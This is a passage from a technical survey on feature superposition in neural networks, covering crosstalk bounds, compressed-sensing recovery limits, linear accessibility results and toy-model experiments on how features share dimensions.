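The theory gives similar figures. A member's cosine similarity with the sum averages about 1/√k, which equals 3/√d when k = d/9 and 2/√d when k = d/4, or 28 and 64 items for d = 256. But at those sizes about half the members fall below the threshold. With 25 items in 256 dimensions, the theory predicts that the test misses about 40% of members, although Mirus and colleagues call their lower limits conservative.

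In a more demanding test, Schlegel and colleagues generated 1,000 random vectors, added between 2 and 50 of them, and retrieved the same number of vectors, choosing those most similar to the sum. They repeated this ten times at each width and found the smallest width at which 99% of the retrieved vectors were correct. For sums of 15 vectors, that width was 470 dimensions with ±1 entries and 510 with normally distributed entries. That is over 30 dimensions per added vector, about three times as many as at the stricter limits of Mirus and colleagues.

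The most efficient of the eleven designs compared needed 320 to 330 dimensions, but these designs used complex numbers or sparse binary vectors combined by a logical OR, which are less like a residual stream. Keeping only the sign of each coordinate in a sum of ±1 vectors raised the number of dimensions needed from 470 to 790. The results agreed well with the analytical predictions available for some of the designs. In a separate test with ten items, the number of dimensions needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

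### What a fitted readout gains

All these capacities are for matched readouts. The linear readout with the smallest mean squared error is the Wiener filter, which is ordinary linear regression. Up to a scale factor, its readout direction for feature i is

rᵢ = C⁻¹uᵢ

where C is the covariance matrix of the sums. Multiplying by the inverse of C turns the readout away from directions in which the sums vary a lot and towards those in which they vary little.

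In simulations with 500 dimensions, Frady and colleagues found that a fitted readout did considerably better than a matched one when the total number of directions, m = kq, was no larger than about d. For larger alphabets, it did no better. The gain was greatest for continuous values, where a fitted readout can recover nearly d numbers accurately, and only other sources of noise limit its precision.

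Unfortunately, this is mostly the regime without superposition. When m is much larger than d and all features are equally active, random directions fill the space evenly, so C is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and C⁻¹uᵢ points in almost the same direction as uᵢ. But features in a language model are not equally active, so there is more room for improvement. If 100 very active features caused most of the crosstalk at d = 4,096, a readout orthogonal to them would remove their contribution and typically lose only about 2.4% of the signal.

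Frady and colleagues also trained the symbols' vectors and the readout together. This performed only as well as using random vectors with a fitted readout, and for larger alphabets it performed only as well as the matched readout. This result is weak evidence about language models because the symbols in the task were random and independent, so there were no co-occurrence patterns to learn.

Nonlinear decoders can extract much more information from the same sum than a standard matched readout. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) puts the matched readout's maximum at about 0.5 bits per dimension. In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) reached 1.40 bits per dimension with smaller alphabets and 1.26 with larger ones.

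Their best methods identify the item they are most confident about, subtract its vector from the sum, and decode the rest again with less crosstalk. If the guess is wrong, the subtraction adds noise. The limits for matched readouts therefore depend on the method of reading as well as the information in the sum, but a single dot product can't do this repeated subtraction.

### Where trained networks depart from the theory

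The theory assumes that directions are random, that active items have equal values, and that items occur independently of one another and of their directions. A trained network violates all of these assumptions to some extent.

Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2024) found in *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* that the token embeddings of GPT-2 small are nearly orthogonal but not random. Related tokens point in similar directions, and different versions of "the" have especially high dot products. *Attention as Binding* (2025) also describes the residual stream as a sum of this kind, but the description is only approximate because learned embeddings are not perfectly orthogonal and attention heads often have several functions.

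Knittel and colleagues also tested whether neurons read sums of such vectors. For each neuron in the first MLP layer, they searched for a set of token embeddings and attention outputs whose plain sum resembled the neuron's input weights. The cosine similarity was at least 0.5 for more than 80% of the neurons. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because there are about 50,000 tokens to choose from. By a rough calculation, taking 50,000 random vectors in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions and adding the 40 closest to a random target would give a similarity of about 0.6.

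The content of the sums is better evidence. One neuron's list was mostly first names, and a neuron in a later layer appeared to promote the word "to" after words like "relation". Setting that neuron's output to zero lowered the score for "to" after "In relation" but not after "I was listening".

Unequal values make it hard to choose a threshold. With 64 active features of value one and d = 4,096, a threshold of 0.6 catches nearly all of them. A feature with a value of 0.3 would pass that threshold less than 1% of the time, and a threshold low enough to catch it would produce thousands of false alarms among a million candidates.

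Dependence between items can cause larger errors, because the overlaps may no longer cancel. Suppose 64 features often occur together and their overlaps with some absent feature average +0.01. This is less than the typical random overlap of 0.016, so the directions would look close enough to orthogonal. But the overlaps add up to 0.64, enough to push the absent feature's reading above a threshold of 0.6. If all candidates had the same shift, picking the largest reading would still work, but a fixed threshold would not.

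## Compressed sensing and the width needed for linear readout

Training could arrange feature directions more carefully than random placement does, and later layers could read them with something other than matched readouts. Some limits from packing theory and compressed sensing still hold for every possible arrangement. Packing theory studies how far apart directions can be. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover long, sparse lists of numbers from a few sums.

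### Packing bounds

The Welch bound, which dates from 1974, limits how small the largest overlap can be. Among any m unit directions in d dimensions, at least one pair satisfies

|uᵢ·uⱼ| ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

The proof uses the m-by-m table of all the overlaps. Its diagonal entries are all one, so its eigenvalues add up to m. Its rank is at most d, so at most d eigenvalues are nonzero. The squared entries have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues. That sum is smallest, at m²/d, when d eigenvalues equal m/d. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal leaves m(m − d)/d, the bound on total squared overlap from the first section. Dividing by the m(m − 1) ordered pairs gives the smallest possible average, and the largest squared overlap can't be below the average.

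For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.0156, almost exactly 1/√d. Among a million random directions, the worst pair overlaps by about 0.11. An arrangement that met the bound would therefore reduce the worst overlap by a factor of seven at most, and it may not exist, because every pair would have to overlap by the same amount. Five directions in a plane, spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon, have the smallest possible total squared overlap, but their largest overlap is 0.81, above the Welch bound of 0.61.

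The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit grows exponentially with width, so the largest overlap, μ, rises very slowly as features are added. For random directions with d = 4,096 and a 1% chance of failure, a bound proved by Garg and colleagues gives a μ of about 0.125 for a million directions and 0.150 for a billion.

The uniform guarantee of Thomas and colleagues requires kμ to be below 0.5, which allows 3 active features when μ is 0.125. Even if a million directions met the Welch bound exactly, this pairwise test would allow at most 32 active features. Shi and colleagues point out that this is a limit of the test. A different argument might guarantee more active features for the same directions.

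A similar bound applies to average squared error. Suppose m features in d dimensions are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, and there is no residual noise. Shi and colleagues show that even the best linear readouts leave a fraction (m − d)/m of the features' variance unexplained. For a million features in 4,096 dimensions, that is 99.6%. Yet with 64 active features, a matched readout with a threshold of 0.6 makes less than one error on average across all million features.

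These results are compatible because small errors in a million readings add up. Typical crosstalk of 0.125 gives a total squared error of about 15,600, while the squared values of the 64 active features add up to 64. The readout with the smallest squared error shrinks every reading to about 0.4% of its size, but it can still detect features if the detection threshold is scaled down to match. Squared error is therefore a poor guide to whether a later layer could detect a feature. The guarantees below for linear readouts limit the largest error in any feature's reading.

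### Collisions between well-separated directions

Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane meet the Welch bound exactly, but they sum to zero, so having all three features equally active looks the same as having none active. If values can be negative, having the first two features active with value 1 also looks the same as having only the third active with value −1, since u₁ + u₂ = −u₃.

Two inputs produce the same vector when the feature directions, weighted by the differences between the inputs' feature values, sum to zero. If each input has at most k active features, at most 2k of these differences are nonzero. Recovering every input therefore requires every set of up to 2k directions to be linearly independent. Small pairwise overlaps guarantee this only for small sets.

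A residual stream needs little width to keep different sets of active features from producing the same vector. Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, note that 2k + 1 random dimensions are enough to determine any k nonzero values, so a 4,096-dimensional stream could hold 2,047 active features. But finding which features are active may require trying every possible set, and a million features can form more than 10⁵³ sets of ten.

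### ℓ1 minimisation

Compressed sensing makes the search practical at the cost of some extra width. Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that one can reconstruct a sparse list of numbers very accurately from a small number of random sums. The method solves a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers handle well. In a residual stream, the list would be the m feature values, and the sums would be the d coordinates of the stream. For some choice of directions, a width of order

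k log(m/k)

is enough to recover every list with at most k nonzero values exactly.

The recovery method, ℓ1 minimisation, considers every list of values that would produce the observed vector x. It picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest total:

minimise |z₁| + … + |zₘ| subject to z₁u₁ + … + zₘuₘ = x

When m exceeds d, infinitely many lists fit x. Most of them use many features whose contributions partly cancel, which makes the total large. The list with the smallest total therefore tends to be sparse.

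With the three plane directions, this method recovers some lists of feature values but not others. Because the directions sum to zero, adding the same number to all three values leaves x unchanged. If only the first feature is active, the true list (1, 0, 0) has a total absolute value of 1, and any such addition increases it, so the method recovers the list. If the first two are active, the true list (1, 1, 0) has a total of 2, but (0, 0, −1) produces the same vector with a total of 1, so the method returns that list instead. Of the twelve ways to choose two features and their signs, it recovers the six in which the signs differ, such as (1, −1, 0). If we also require that values can't be negative, it recovers (1, 1, 0) as well.

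The restricted isometry condition rules out failures of this kind. It requires every sparse list of values to produce a vector of roughly the length it would have if the directions were orthogonal:

(1 − c)(z₁² + … + zₘ²) ≤ |x|² ≤ (1 + c)(z₁² + … + zₘ²)

This must hold for every list with at most 2k nonzero values. The difference between any two lists with k nonzero values is such a list, so two different inputs always produce clearly different vectors. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) cites a proof that ℓ1 minimisation recovers every list with k nonzero values if c is below √2 − 1, or about 0.41. If x contains a limited amount of noise, a version of the method still gives approximately correct values.

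The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the three plane directions and k = 1, c is 0.5, which fails the condition, yet ℓ1 minimisation still recovers any single active feature. Random directions satisfy the condition with high probability at a width of order k log(m/k). Shi and colleagues note that, for a trained model, one would have to check that the learned directions have the required property.

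### Where ℓ1 minimisation starts to fail

For random directions, Donoho and Tanner calculated the constants that "of order k log(m/k)" leaves out. When d and m are large and m is much larger than d, ℓ1 minimisation recovers nearly all inputs with up to

k ≈ d / (2 ln(m/d))

active features, and above this threshold it soon fails on most of them. It recovers every input, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the directions, up to about

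k ≈ d / (2e ln(m/(d√π)))

For d = 4,096 and a million features, these formulas give 372 and 153. The first is accurate at this ratio of features to dimensions, but the second somewhat overstates the true threshold.

Requiring values to be nonnegative helps most when m is not much larger than d. It raises the first threshold from 38% to 56% of d when there are twice as many features as dimensions, but makes little difference when there are hundreds of times as many.

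These calculations assume normally distributed directions. Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, tested eight other kinds of matrix, including random ±1s and random rows of a Fourier-type matrix. They solved nearly three million problems, with m between 200 and 1,600, and counted a success when the answer was correct to six digits. Half of the attempts succeeded at close to the number of active features that the theory predicts for normal directions. The small discrepancies shrank as the problems grew.

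The tests suggest that learned directions don't have to be normally distributed for the thresholds to apply. But the active features in the experiments were chosen at random, whereas features in text often occur together, and none of the matrices had clusters of related directions like those in GPT-2's embeddings. Some structure does matter, since the method fails completely if all the directions are the same.

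### A width that grows with the square of k

ℓ1 minimisation has to work out all the active features together. A probe or a neuron in the next layer only takes a dot product, which is much more restrictive. Garg and colleagues therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation is the familiar claim that the stream is a sum of scaled feature directions. Linear accessibility means that every feature has a fixed readout direction rᵢ such that

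|rᵢ·x − zᵢ| < ε

for every input with at most k active features and values between −1 and 1. *Toy Models of Superposition* suggests that the first property brings the second with it, because a neuron can select any linearly represented feature. Garg and colleagues show that guaranteeing the second can take far more width.

For a fixed error ε, they prove that a width of order k² log m is enough, and that a width of at least order

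(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

is necessary. The upper bound follows from the pairwise test, using random directions whose overlaps are all below ε/k. The lower bound is more surprising because it covers every choice of directions and readouts, including readouts fitted separately for each feature.

A natural way to prove the lower bound would be to show that, if d is too small, some feature's direction overlaps many others. This fails because feature directions can overlap heavily without harming fitted readouts. The proof instead uses the table of dot products rᵢ·uⱼ between readout and feature directions, in these steps:

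1. The table has rank at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to one. A theorem by the mathematician Noga Alon implies that such a table must have a large entry off the diagonal if its rank is too small for its size.
2. The same applies to the smaller table for any subset of the features. If d is below the bound, every subset of m/(4k + 1) features contains a pair in which one feature contributes more than ε/k to the other's reading.
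3. Draw a graph with a dot for each feature and a line between every two that interfere this much. Every subset of that size contains a line, and Turán's theorem, a classical result about graphs, then gives a minimum number of lines overall. There are enough that some readout picks up more than ε/k from each of at least 2k other features.
4. At least k of those contributions have the same sign. Making those k features active with value one produces crosstalk above ε, so the readouts don't meet the requirement.

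With a million features and k = 20, for example, the subsets contain about 12,300 features each. If d is too small, some readout has 40 strongly interfering features, at least 20 of which shift it in the same direction. The required width depends on the square of k because, in Alon's theorem, the required rank grows roughly as one over the square of the largest allowed entry. That entry is ε/k, so doubling the number of active features halves it and requires about four times the width.

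The lower bound applies when ε is larger than √5·k^1.5/√m, which for a million features and an error of 0.5 means up to 36 active features. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because a bound that grew with the square of k would eventually exceed m, and a width of m is always enough to give every feature its own dimension. The proof leaves the constant unspecified, so the lower bound doesn't determine exactly how many active features a 4,096-dimensional stream allows.

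For a fixed number of active features, the number of possible features can still grow exponentially with width. But a later layer can't use them all at once. Garg and colleagues note that a layer has only as many readouts as neurons, so each layer must do more than extract individual features.

### What fitted readouts can and cannot fix

Garg and colleagues illustrate the role of fitted readouts with two features in a plane:

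| Feature | Feature direction | Readout direction |
|---|---|---|
| "happy" | (1, 0) | (1, −1/√3) |
| "cat" | (1/2, √3/2) | (0, 2/√3) |

The feature directions overlap by 0.5, so a matched readout of "happy" would return 0.5 for a text about an unhappy cat. The fitted readouts, however, are exact for both features. This example has no superposition because it has two features in two dimensions.

With superposition, linear readout can work as well for heavily overlapping feature directions as for nearly orthogonal ones. Take nearly orthogonal unit vectors cᵢ and two more unit vectors, a and b, orthogonal to each other and to all the cᵢ. Use cᵢ + 3a, scaled to length one, as the direction of feature i, and a suitable multiple of cᵢ + 3b as its readout. Any two feature directions then have an overlap of about 0.9, as do any two readout directions after scaling to length one, and each readout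 is at an angle of about 84 degrees to its own feature's direction. The readouts still return exactly the same values as matched readouts of the original cᵢ, because a and b contribute nothing to the dot products between readouts and feature directions. This slightly simplifies a construction by Garg and colleagues.

The disadvantage is that long readout vectors amplify noise. A readout that returns the full value of its feature has a dot product of one with the feature's unit direction, so its length must be one divided by the cosine of the angle between them. In this example, the length is 10, so the readout amplifies random noise tenfold. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that if feature and readout vectors all have length close to one and the allowed error is small, each readout must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and different features must have nearly orthogonal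 directions.

Adding a bias and an activation function doesn't remove the quadratic requirement either. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either zero or one, with a separate threshold for each feature, provided that k is below √m. The argument is similar, except that the interfering features now cause a classification error, because together they can push an inactive feature's reading above its threshold or an active feature's below it.

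The result also applies to a neuron that computes a dot product, adds a bias and applies an increasing activation function. If the neuron's output is positive exactly when a feature is active, its dot product must be larger for every input with the feature than for any input without it, so a plain threshold on that dot product would work just as well. Activation functions can still reduce average error, as when a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) separates two features that share a dimension with opposite signs. The lower bound doesn't cover decoders with several layers, a case Garg and colleagues leave as an open problem.

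### A width that grows in proportion to k

A model doesn't necessarily need readouts that work for every conceivable set of active features. Vompa asks how much width random directions need to handle a given set with high probability. The feature directions are independent and equally likely to point anywhere, and the readouts are matched. The active features can have any values between −1 and 1, as long as these don't depend on the directions. Without noise, every feature's error stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

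d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The width is now proportional to k, as in the per-input bound that Thomas and colleagues gave for hyperdimensional computing.

The proof begins with the overlap between one fixed direction and one random one. Vompa shows that large overlaps are no more likely than a normal distribution with variance 1/d would suggest, in the sense that the same exponential bound applies. For k active features, the probability that the crosstalk in one reading reaches t is then at most

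2·exp(−dt²/(2k))

Multiplying by the m features gives an upper limit on the chance that any reading is wrong by ε or more.

Noise uses up part of the allowed error. Reserving a share α for noise leaves only (1 − α)ε for crosstalk and increases the required width by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². Reserving a fifth, for instance, increases it by 56%. Vompa notes that this division is cautious. In practice, crosstalk and noise seldom reach their limits together, and because they are independent, their variances add rather than their magnitudes. Scaling the whole residual stream to a fixed length, as transformers typically do before a layer reads it, doesn't change the ratio of signal to crosstalk.

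Vompa tested the theory by simulating random directions, with 40,000 trials for each combination of width (64 to 512), number of features (512 to 4,096) and number of active features (2 to 24). The comparison included only settings with at least 100 failures, a rate of 0.25%, to avoid relying on a handful of errors. As failures became rarer, the measured rate approached the rate predicted by a normal approximation. The simulations support the calculation for random directions, but they can't show whether trained models have such directions, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative.

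A model could also reduce crosstalk when it writes features to the stream. If an active feature with value one would read as zero because of interference, writing it with value two would raise the reading to one. This changes the other readings too, so Vompa uses an optimiser to choose all the active values together. In simulations with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, this method separated active from inactive features better than an ordinary linear readout of unadjusted values.

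### Why the two results are compatible

Garg and colleagues require one set of directions and readouts to work for every set of k active features. Vompa fixes the set of active features first, then draws the directions at random. The 1% failure rate is a probability over that draw, the feature values and any noise.

The same directions can meet Vompa's requirement but not that of Garg and colleagues. Suppose a million features have random directions with d = 4,096. For any one feature, the 26 others with the largest positive overlaps have an average overlap of about 0.067. If all 26 are active with value one, they add about 1.7 to its reading, more than three times the allowed error of 0.5. A set of 26 chosen without looking at the directions would almost always keep the error within 0.5, but there are about 10¹²⁹ possible sets, so even a tiny fraction of them is an enormous number.

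A trained model has only one collection of feature directions, which could be a bad draw. But since at most 1% of sets of active features fail on average over random draws of the directions, at most one draw in ten can fail on more than 10% of the sets. Most draws therefore work for most sets, although the sets that fail could still be common in real text.

### Three, 26 and a few hundred active features

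The table compares these results for d = 4,096 and a million possible features. For linear readouts, the allowed error is 0.5 and the chance of failure is 1% over random directions.

| Method of reading | Inputs it must handle | Basis for the limit | Active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched readout | Every set | Largest pairwise overlap | 3 |
| Matched readout | Every set | Vompa's crosstalk bound, applied to all sets | 5 |
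| Matched readout | A given set | Vompa's crosstalk bound | 26 |
| Matched readout | A given set | Normal approximation | 31 |
| ℓ1 minimisation | Every set | Donoho and Tanner's threshold | Below 153 |
| ℓ1 minimisation | Nearly all sets | Donoho and Tanner's threshold | About 372 |

The limit of 3 is low partly because the pairwise test assumes that the largest overlap occurs repeatedly in the same set. Applying Vompa's bound on crosstalk to every feature and every possible set raises the limit to 5. The remaining gap between 5 and 26 comes from requiring a guarantee for all sets instead of a given one.

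Vompa's bound is slightly conservative. It allows 26 active features, while the normal approximation allows 31. If the features are always zero or one, raising the threshold to about 0.61 would increase the number to about 46. The higher threshold helps because inactive features, which can cause false alarms, far outnumber active ones, which can be missed.

The ℓ1 figures are less directly comparable because they describe exact recovery without noise, in the limit of large d and m, and don't correspond to a failure rate of exactly 1%. However, Donoho and Tanner found in experiments that the change from success to failure gets sharper as problems grow, so a few hundred active features is a reasonable estimate for typical inputs. With 372 active features, about the most that ℓ1 minimisation can usually recover exactly, a matched readout with a threshold of 0.5 would produce nearly 50,000 false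 alarms among the million features.

That advantage requires knowing all million directions and solving an optimisation problem for each token. Iterative methods approximate the solution by estimating the features, subtracting their contributions and correcting the estimates. Some sparse autoencoders use encoders of this kind. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out a similar procedure over several layers, but it is unknown how far trained models do this. If they do, they could use combinations of features too dense for any linear probe to read reliably.

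## Trained toy networks that share dimensions among features

The per-input bounds assume random feature directions, but training could arrange the directions differently. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody has a list of its true features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks on artificial features, so that they could read each feature's direction from the weights.

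### A network that compresses known features

The network receives the values of m independent features. Each value is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The network adds up the features' directions, scaled by these values, to get a vector x with d dimensions. It then estimates each value from x:

ẑᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i, which need not have length one, and bᵢ is a bias. This is a matched readout followed by a ReLU. Training minimises the squared errors, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ:

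I₁(z₁ − ẑ₁)² + … + Iₘ(zₘ − ẑₘ)²

Without the ReLU, the best such network represents the d most important features and drops the rest, however rarely the features are active. With the ReLU, it does the same when all features are always active, but stores more features as they become sparser. In a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, the less important features began to overlap first, and the most important ones kept dedicated dimensions until the features were much sparser.

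Negative crosstalk does not harm inactive features, because the ReLU turns any reading below zero into zero, the correct value. A slightly negative bias removes small positive crosstalk by pushing those readings below zero too. The bias also lowers the readings of active features, so the network lengthens their directions to compensate.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying how often the features were active and how important the second one was. Depending on these settings, the networks did not represent the second feature, used the whole dimension for it, or stored the two features in opposite directions. The best solution changes abruptly at the points where the calculated losses of these solutions cross.

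### Two features in one dimension

Two features stored in opposite directions form an antipodal pair, and Shi and colleagues work out how well each can be read. Suppose the features z₁ and z₂ each independently equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With directions 1 and −1, the stored number is x = z₁ − z₂. The readout is ReLU(x) for the first feature and ReLU(−x) for the second. The table shows the readings of feature 1, with the best linear prediction, p + x/2, calculated for p = 0.01.

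| Active features | x | ReLU reading of feature 1 | Best linear reading of feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Feature 1 only | 1 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Feature 2 only | −1 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². A feature's variance is p(1 − p), so the readout explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance. This fraction is 99% at p = 0.01 and approaches 100% as the features become sparser.

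The best linear readout explains exactly half the variance for every p, because the two features contribute equally to the variance of x and a linear readout can't discard the other feature's half. As Shi and colleagues point out, a low linear score therefore doesn't show that a feature is absent. The limit applies to estimating the feature's value, but a linear probe with a threshold of x = 0.5 would detect feature 1 as reliably as the ReLU does.

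The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always read the other as zero, which gives an average squared error of p. The antipodal pair gets both features wrong when both are active, which gives an average squared error of 2p². This error is smaller than p whenever p is below one half, and fifty times smaller at p = 0.01.

### Feature capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

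Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / [(wᵢ·w₁)² + … + (wᵢ·wₘ)²]

For directions of length one, a feature's capacity is one divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with all features, including its overlap of 1 with itself. A feature orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1, and a dropped feature has a capacity of 0. The capacities of all features add up to at most d.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Capacity |
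|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5, twice | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33, three times | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31, twice; −0.81, twice | 2/5 |

If features are independent and have equal variance, a feature's capacity is also the share of its variance that a matched linear readout can explain after rescaling. This is why each feature in an antipodal pair has a capacity of one half. For a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, capacity averages about 0.4%, which agrees with the limit on squared error from compressed sensing.

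Elhage and colleagues measured these fractions in networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. As the features became sparser, their capacities clustered at the values in the table and at 3/8, which belongs to a twisted cube with eight corners. Antipodal pairs were the main arrangement over a wide range of sparsity. The shapes lay in mutually orthogonal subspaces, so features in different shapes did not interfere. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) has since given a full mathematical description of the geometry in this toy model.

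In a network made entirely of antipodal pairs, the squared overlaps have the smallest possible total, about half the total for the same number of random directions. If active features have value one, the root-mean-square crosstalk is about √(k/(2d)), somewhat less than the √(k/d) for random directions. This figure describes almost no individual reading, because each feature overlaps only with its partner, so its crosstalk is either zero or as large as a full signal.

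The shapes probably don't carry over directly to language models. Elhage and colleagues suspected that they were partly specific to the toy model. Even the densest shape holds only 8/3 features per dimension, whereas a residual stream may hold thousands. The shapes also depend on what the network computes. Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features, v₁z₁² + … + vₘzₘ², with fewer neurons than features. Its best solution puts all the features that share dimensions into one large, less regular block.

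That model does give an exact rule for which features share. Let K be the average fourth power of a feature's value, after scaling the feature to mean zero and variance one. K is 3 for a normal distribution and larger for sparse features. If K is at most 3, every feature gets a whole dimension or none. Otherwise, a feature gets part of a dimension when its importance vᵢ satisfies

2λ/(K − 1) < vᵢ < λ

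where λ is a cutoff that depends on the available width. More important features get a dimension each, and the network drops less important ones. For a feature that is active 1% of the time and normally distributed when active, K is 300. Features with as little as 1/150 of the importance needed for a whole dimension then get part of one.

### Correlated features

The features in these experiments are independent, whereas words and topics in real text are often correlated. Suppose two features with values of zero or one always occur together. A network can give both the same direction in one dimension, with length 1/√2. When they are active, each matched reading gets 0.5 from its own feature and 0.5 from crosstalk with the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1. If only one feature is active, both readings are 0.5, when they should be 1 and 0.

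Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that this happens more generally. A trained network without a ReLU reads each feature as its true value minus some error εᵢ, so the crosstalk in the reading must be

(1 − |wᵢ|²)zᵢ − εᵢ

If the feature values vary together so closely that d dimensions capture all their variation, the error is zero. The crosstalk in each feature is then proportional to that feature's own value, and it adds back exactly the amount lost because wᵢ is shortened.

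Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on Wikipedia text to see whether networks with a ReLU do the same. Each of the about 1.6 million training examples was a list of zeros and ones showing which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as prepositions, appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The features were therefore known and had realistic correlations.

With 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, which matched how often they occur together. January, for example, appears more often with February and December than with August. A linear readout explained 98% of the months' variance even though none of their directions were orthogonal. "Christmas" lay near "December", so "December" raised the reading for "Christmas", but the contributions of all twelve months together nearly cancelled.

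The network could barely reconstruct the word "Beatles" or the surnames of the band's members when they were presented alone. In real passages, it explained more than half of their variance, because related words contributed to their readings. The network reconstructed "Beatles" better in context than alone for 81% of the test passages that contained the word. The negative bias and ReLU suppressed false readings in similar passages without it.

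In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could explain at least half the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed the nonlinear readout. The network is much simpler than a language model, and Prieto and colleagues don't have a complete theory of when overlap helps and when the network has to filter it out.

When features are correlated, crosstalk depends on the rest of the text, which undermines the assumption that it is random noise that averages zero. It tends to raise the readings of features that usually occur in that context, which helps when they are present but produces false readings when they are absent.

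Correlations between features also make the pattern of interference less arbitrary. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten networks per setting that differ only in their random starting point. With 30 uncorrelated classes in 10 dimensions, the overlaps between particular classes had an average correlation of only 0.17 from one network to another, so chance largely determined which classes interfered. When correlations linked all the inputs, the average between networks was 0.88.

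A regular shape isn't always a sign of overlapping features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another, using data in which no two cities were correlated. A linear probe could still recover the cities' coordinates from the network and reconstruct the map. Keeping only the directions that encoded the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, and removing them lowered it to 22%. The map reflects two quantities that the network uses in its calculations, so it doesn't need a thousand overlapping features to represent the cities.

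### Why computing takes more width than storing

The toy model only has to return its inputs, whereas a language model's layers also compute new features from old ones. Adler and Shavit (2024) study a simple version of this computation in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. The input features are either on or off, and each of m outputs should be on exactly when two particular inputs are both on. Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition.

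If only a fixed number of features are active at once, storing the outputs takes a width of order log m. Computing them takes at least order

√(m log m)

neurons. Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes them without error using order √m · log m neurons, so the lower bound is nearly tight.

The difference arises because a network's weights have to encode which inputs belong to which output. Even a fixed collection of m input pairs can be assigned to the outputs in m! ways. A network design that can handle every assignment needs a different setting of the weights for each, which takes at least log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log₂ m. A fixed number of d-by-d weight matrices, with a fixed number of bits per weight, holds only on the order of d² bits, so d must be at least on the order of √(m log m).

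For example, a single 4,096-by-4,096 matrix with 8-bit weights holds about 134 million bits, enough to specify at most 6.3 million such outputs. By contrast, 4,096 dimensions have room for about 6 × 10¹⁷ directions with overlaps below 0.2. The true limit for a language model could be higher, because the model has many layers and the functions it has learned may follow patterns that take fewer bits to describe than an arbitrary assignment. It could also be lower, because Adler and Shavit's construction grows by a factor of order k·2ᵏ·log m when k inputs are active, so it is practical only for very sparse inputs.

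Whether training finds such solutions depends on the loss. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which networks with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Braun and colleagues found a lower loss than a network would get by computing 50 features perfectly and dropping the rest, which suggested that the features shared neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the target outputs, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. On a corrected task, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that training with squared error produced a network that computed half the features and dropped the rest. Raising errors to the fourth power, which penalizes dropping a feature much more heavily, produced a network in which each feature used five to seven neurons and shared them with other features.

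### How crosstalk builds up across layers

A layer that computes new features also passes on errors from its readings. Suppose 64 features are active, each with value one, at d = 4,096. A layer with 16,384 neurons reads a different feature with each neuron, including all the active ones, and typical crosstalk is 0.125. If the layer writes every reading along a new random direction, the squared errors add up to 256, four times the total for the 64 true signals. Typical crosstalk then rises to 0.28 in the next layer and 0.63 in the one after that.

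Setting readings below 0.5 to zero removes nearly all of this. On average, only about one inactive feature would pass the threshold every two tokens, and the next layer's crosstalk would stay at about 0.13. The active features' readings would still become less accurate from layer to layer. Rounding them to one would prevent this but erase any information in their exact values.

Constructions for deep networks use the same idea. Shi and colleagues describe one by Hänni and colleagues, which alternates layers that compute with layers that clean up the result. Adler and Shavit's network produces exact outputs, so any number of copies can be stacked without accumulating errors. Both designs are for features that are either on or off, and neither shows that language models clean up their features this way.

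### Measured overlap in trained models

Liu and colleagues connect overlap with a model's loss. They trained the toy model on up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and used the training algorithm to control how many it represented. When the model dropped most features, the loss depended mainly on how often those features occurred. When it represented them all, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d over a wide range of frequency patterns, as expected if the loss came from squared overlaps.

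The feature directions in those networks differed slightly from random ones. About d²/2 of the more frequent features had longer vectors, and their squared overlaps averaged close to the Welch bound. These vectors were more evenly spread than random directions, while those of the rarer features overlapped more.

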